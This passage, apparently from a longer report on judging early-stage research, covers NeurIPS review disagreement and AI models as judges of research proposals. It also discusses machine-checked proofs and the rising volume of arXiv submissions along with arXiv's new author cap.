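| Papers they disagreed about | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | About 50% | About 51% |

At the 2014 acceptance rate, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 36% of the papers. The real committees disagreed on fewer, but if the organisers had repeated the review with different reviewers, about half the accepted papers would have changed.

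Cortes and Lawrence traced much of this to individual opinion. They split each reviewer's score for a paper into three parts:

score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's personal opinion of the paper

Apart from differences in reviewers' leniency, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (1.28 and 1.27 in the study's units). Two reviewers' scores for the same paper should therefore correlate at about 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, two reviewers have a two in three chance of putting a random pair of papers in the same order (1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π).

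The safety researchers agreed about as much as NeurIPS reviewers only when they were strongly confident and had discussed the proposals. This doesn't show that safety researchers have worse taste, because NeurIPS reviewers read finished papers with results, and those papers probably varied more in quality. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) is a closer comparison. In that study, people chose between research proposals written by language models, and their agreement was 0.238 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Low agreement therefore seems to be common when people judge research that nobody has done yet.

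Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. They found no significant relationship among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, higher scores correlated weakly with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than at identifying the best ones. However, one rejected paper got more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations measure influence rather than correctness or usefulness, but most early alignment theory has not had even this limited check.

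The experiments don't show which committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence note that if two committees both accepted papers according to the number of references, they would agree perfectly but still choose badly. NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that even co-authors disagreed about the quality of their own papers, and suggests that there may be "no objectively right answer".

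Cortes and Lawrence add that it may be better for judges to make different mistakes, so that one type of paper isn't always rejected. Suppose each judge has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a good paper. If two judges' mistakes are independent, the paper has a 75% chance of being accepted by at least one of them. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 50%. In early alignment theory, many judges had learned their taste at MIRI or from its staff, so a second opinion was often less independent than it looked.

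### AI models as judges

AI models could give newcomers a cheap second opinion if their judgement were good enough. Baig and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the researcher's preference on 41% of the 92 benchmark pairs and Claude Fable 5 on 60%, with 17 other models in between. Each figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so these results don't distinguish most of the models from chance or from each other.

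The gap between 60% and the human figure of 77% is not a fair measure of who has better taste, because the researchers whose preferences set the standard had discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model judged alone. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals for different questions, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

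The newest models in that study came out in July 2026. *rTaste* (October 2026) tested later models by asking them to propose five cheap experiments and predict which would succeed. Most of the experiments that its AI judges considered non-obvious came from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models were worse at judging their own proposals, which is the skill a newcomer would need from them.

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with papers that researchers in the same areas published in 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated a set of the proposals below the human papers, and the largest gap was in how likely they thought the work was to succeed. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. *IdeaTaste* concludes that these proposals were weaker, which may be right, but the experts were predicting success and had no practice judging ideas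 that no one else had proposed.

### What machine-checked proofs change

AI has changed how people judge validity much more than how they judge relevance. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used such software for their 2015 paper on self-reference. Writing these proofs by hand is slow, so few alignment theorists did it. By late 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics and computer science, and a newcomer could ask one to formalise a much easier theorem.

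A reader can rely on a machine-checked proof without knowing the author or following every step, but has to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means. A proof checker would have caught the gap in Lemma 7 of MIRI's paper on delayed feedback straight away, without an outside reviewer's close reading.

It would not have settled the dispute over that paper's definition of regret, or shown Turner that trained systems might not behave like the optimal policies in his theorems. Both doubts were about whether the mathematics described the right thing.

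AI systems that make proofs easier can also help a little with judging definitions. A theorist can ask one to check a new definition for absurd consequences or contradictory conditions, as Maximilian Snyder did by hand for the shutdown problem. This could rule out bad definitions before anyone else spends time on them. Definitions that pass will be consistent, but somebody will still have to decide whether they matter.

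A difficult proof used to show that a newcomer was able and had thought about a subject for a long time, which is partly why funders looked at mathematics medals and finished papers. If an AI system wrote the proof, a funder learns much less about the newcomer and has to rely more on judging their choice of problem, the kind of judgement on which experts seem to agree least.

### More papers than people can read

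Judges also have far more to read. In September 2026, authors sent 40,363 papers to arXiv, the main server where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post work before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that this was about twice as many as in September 2024 and four times as many as in September 2016. The submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. One person who gave each paper the ten minutes that the safety researchers spent on a proposal would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work.

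On 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris explained that a practical limit used to exist on how fast people could write papers, and volunteer moderators dealt with the few who far exceeded it. AI tools had made that limit unclear, so arXiv introduced the cap as a stopgap while it improved its moderation. The cap had little immediate effect on the total, since about 42,000 new papers arrived in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

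Avasthi (2026) accepted that arXiv's moderators were under real pressure, but objected that arXiv had tied the amount of science on record to its volunteers' time, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. But the moderators mostly screen papers and don't decide which ones are important, so readers would have to decide that even if the server had unlimited space.

The cap is likely to affect newcomers more than established groups. Rejected papers count towards it, so someone still learning what the moderators will accept can use up a month's allowance without getting a paper posted. As the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, while a newcomer working alone can't.
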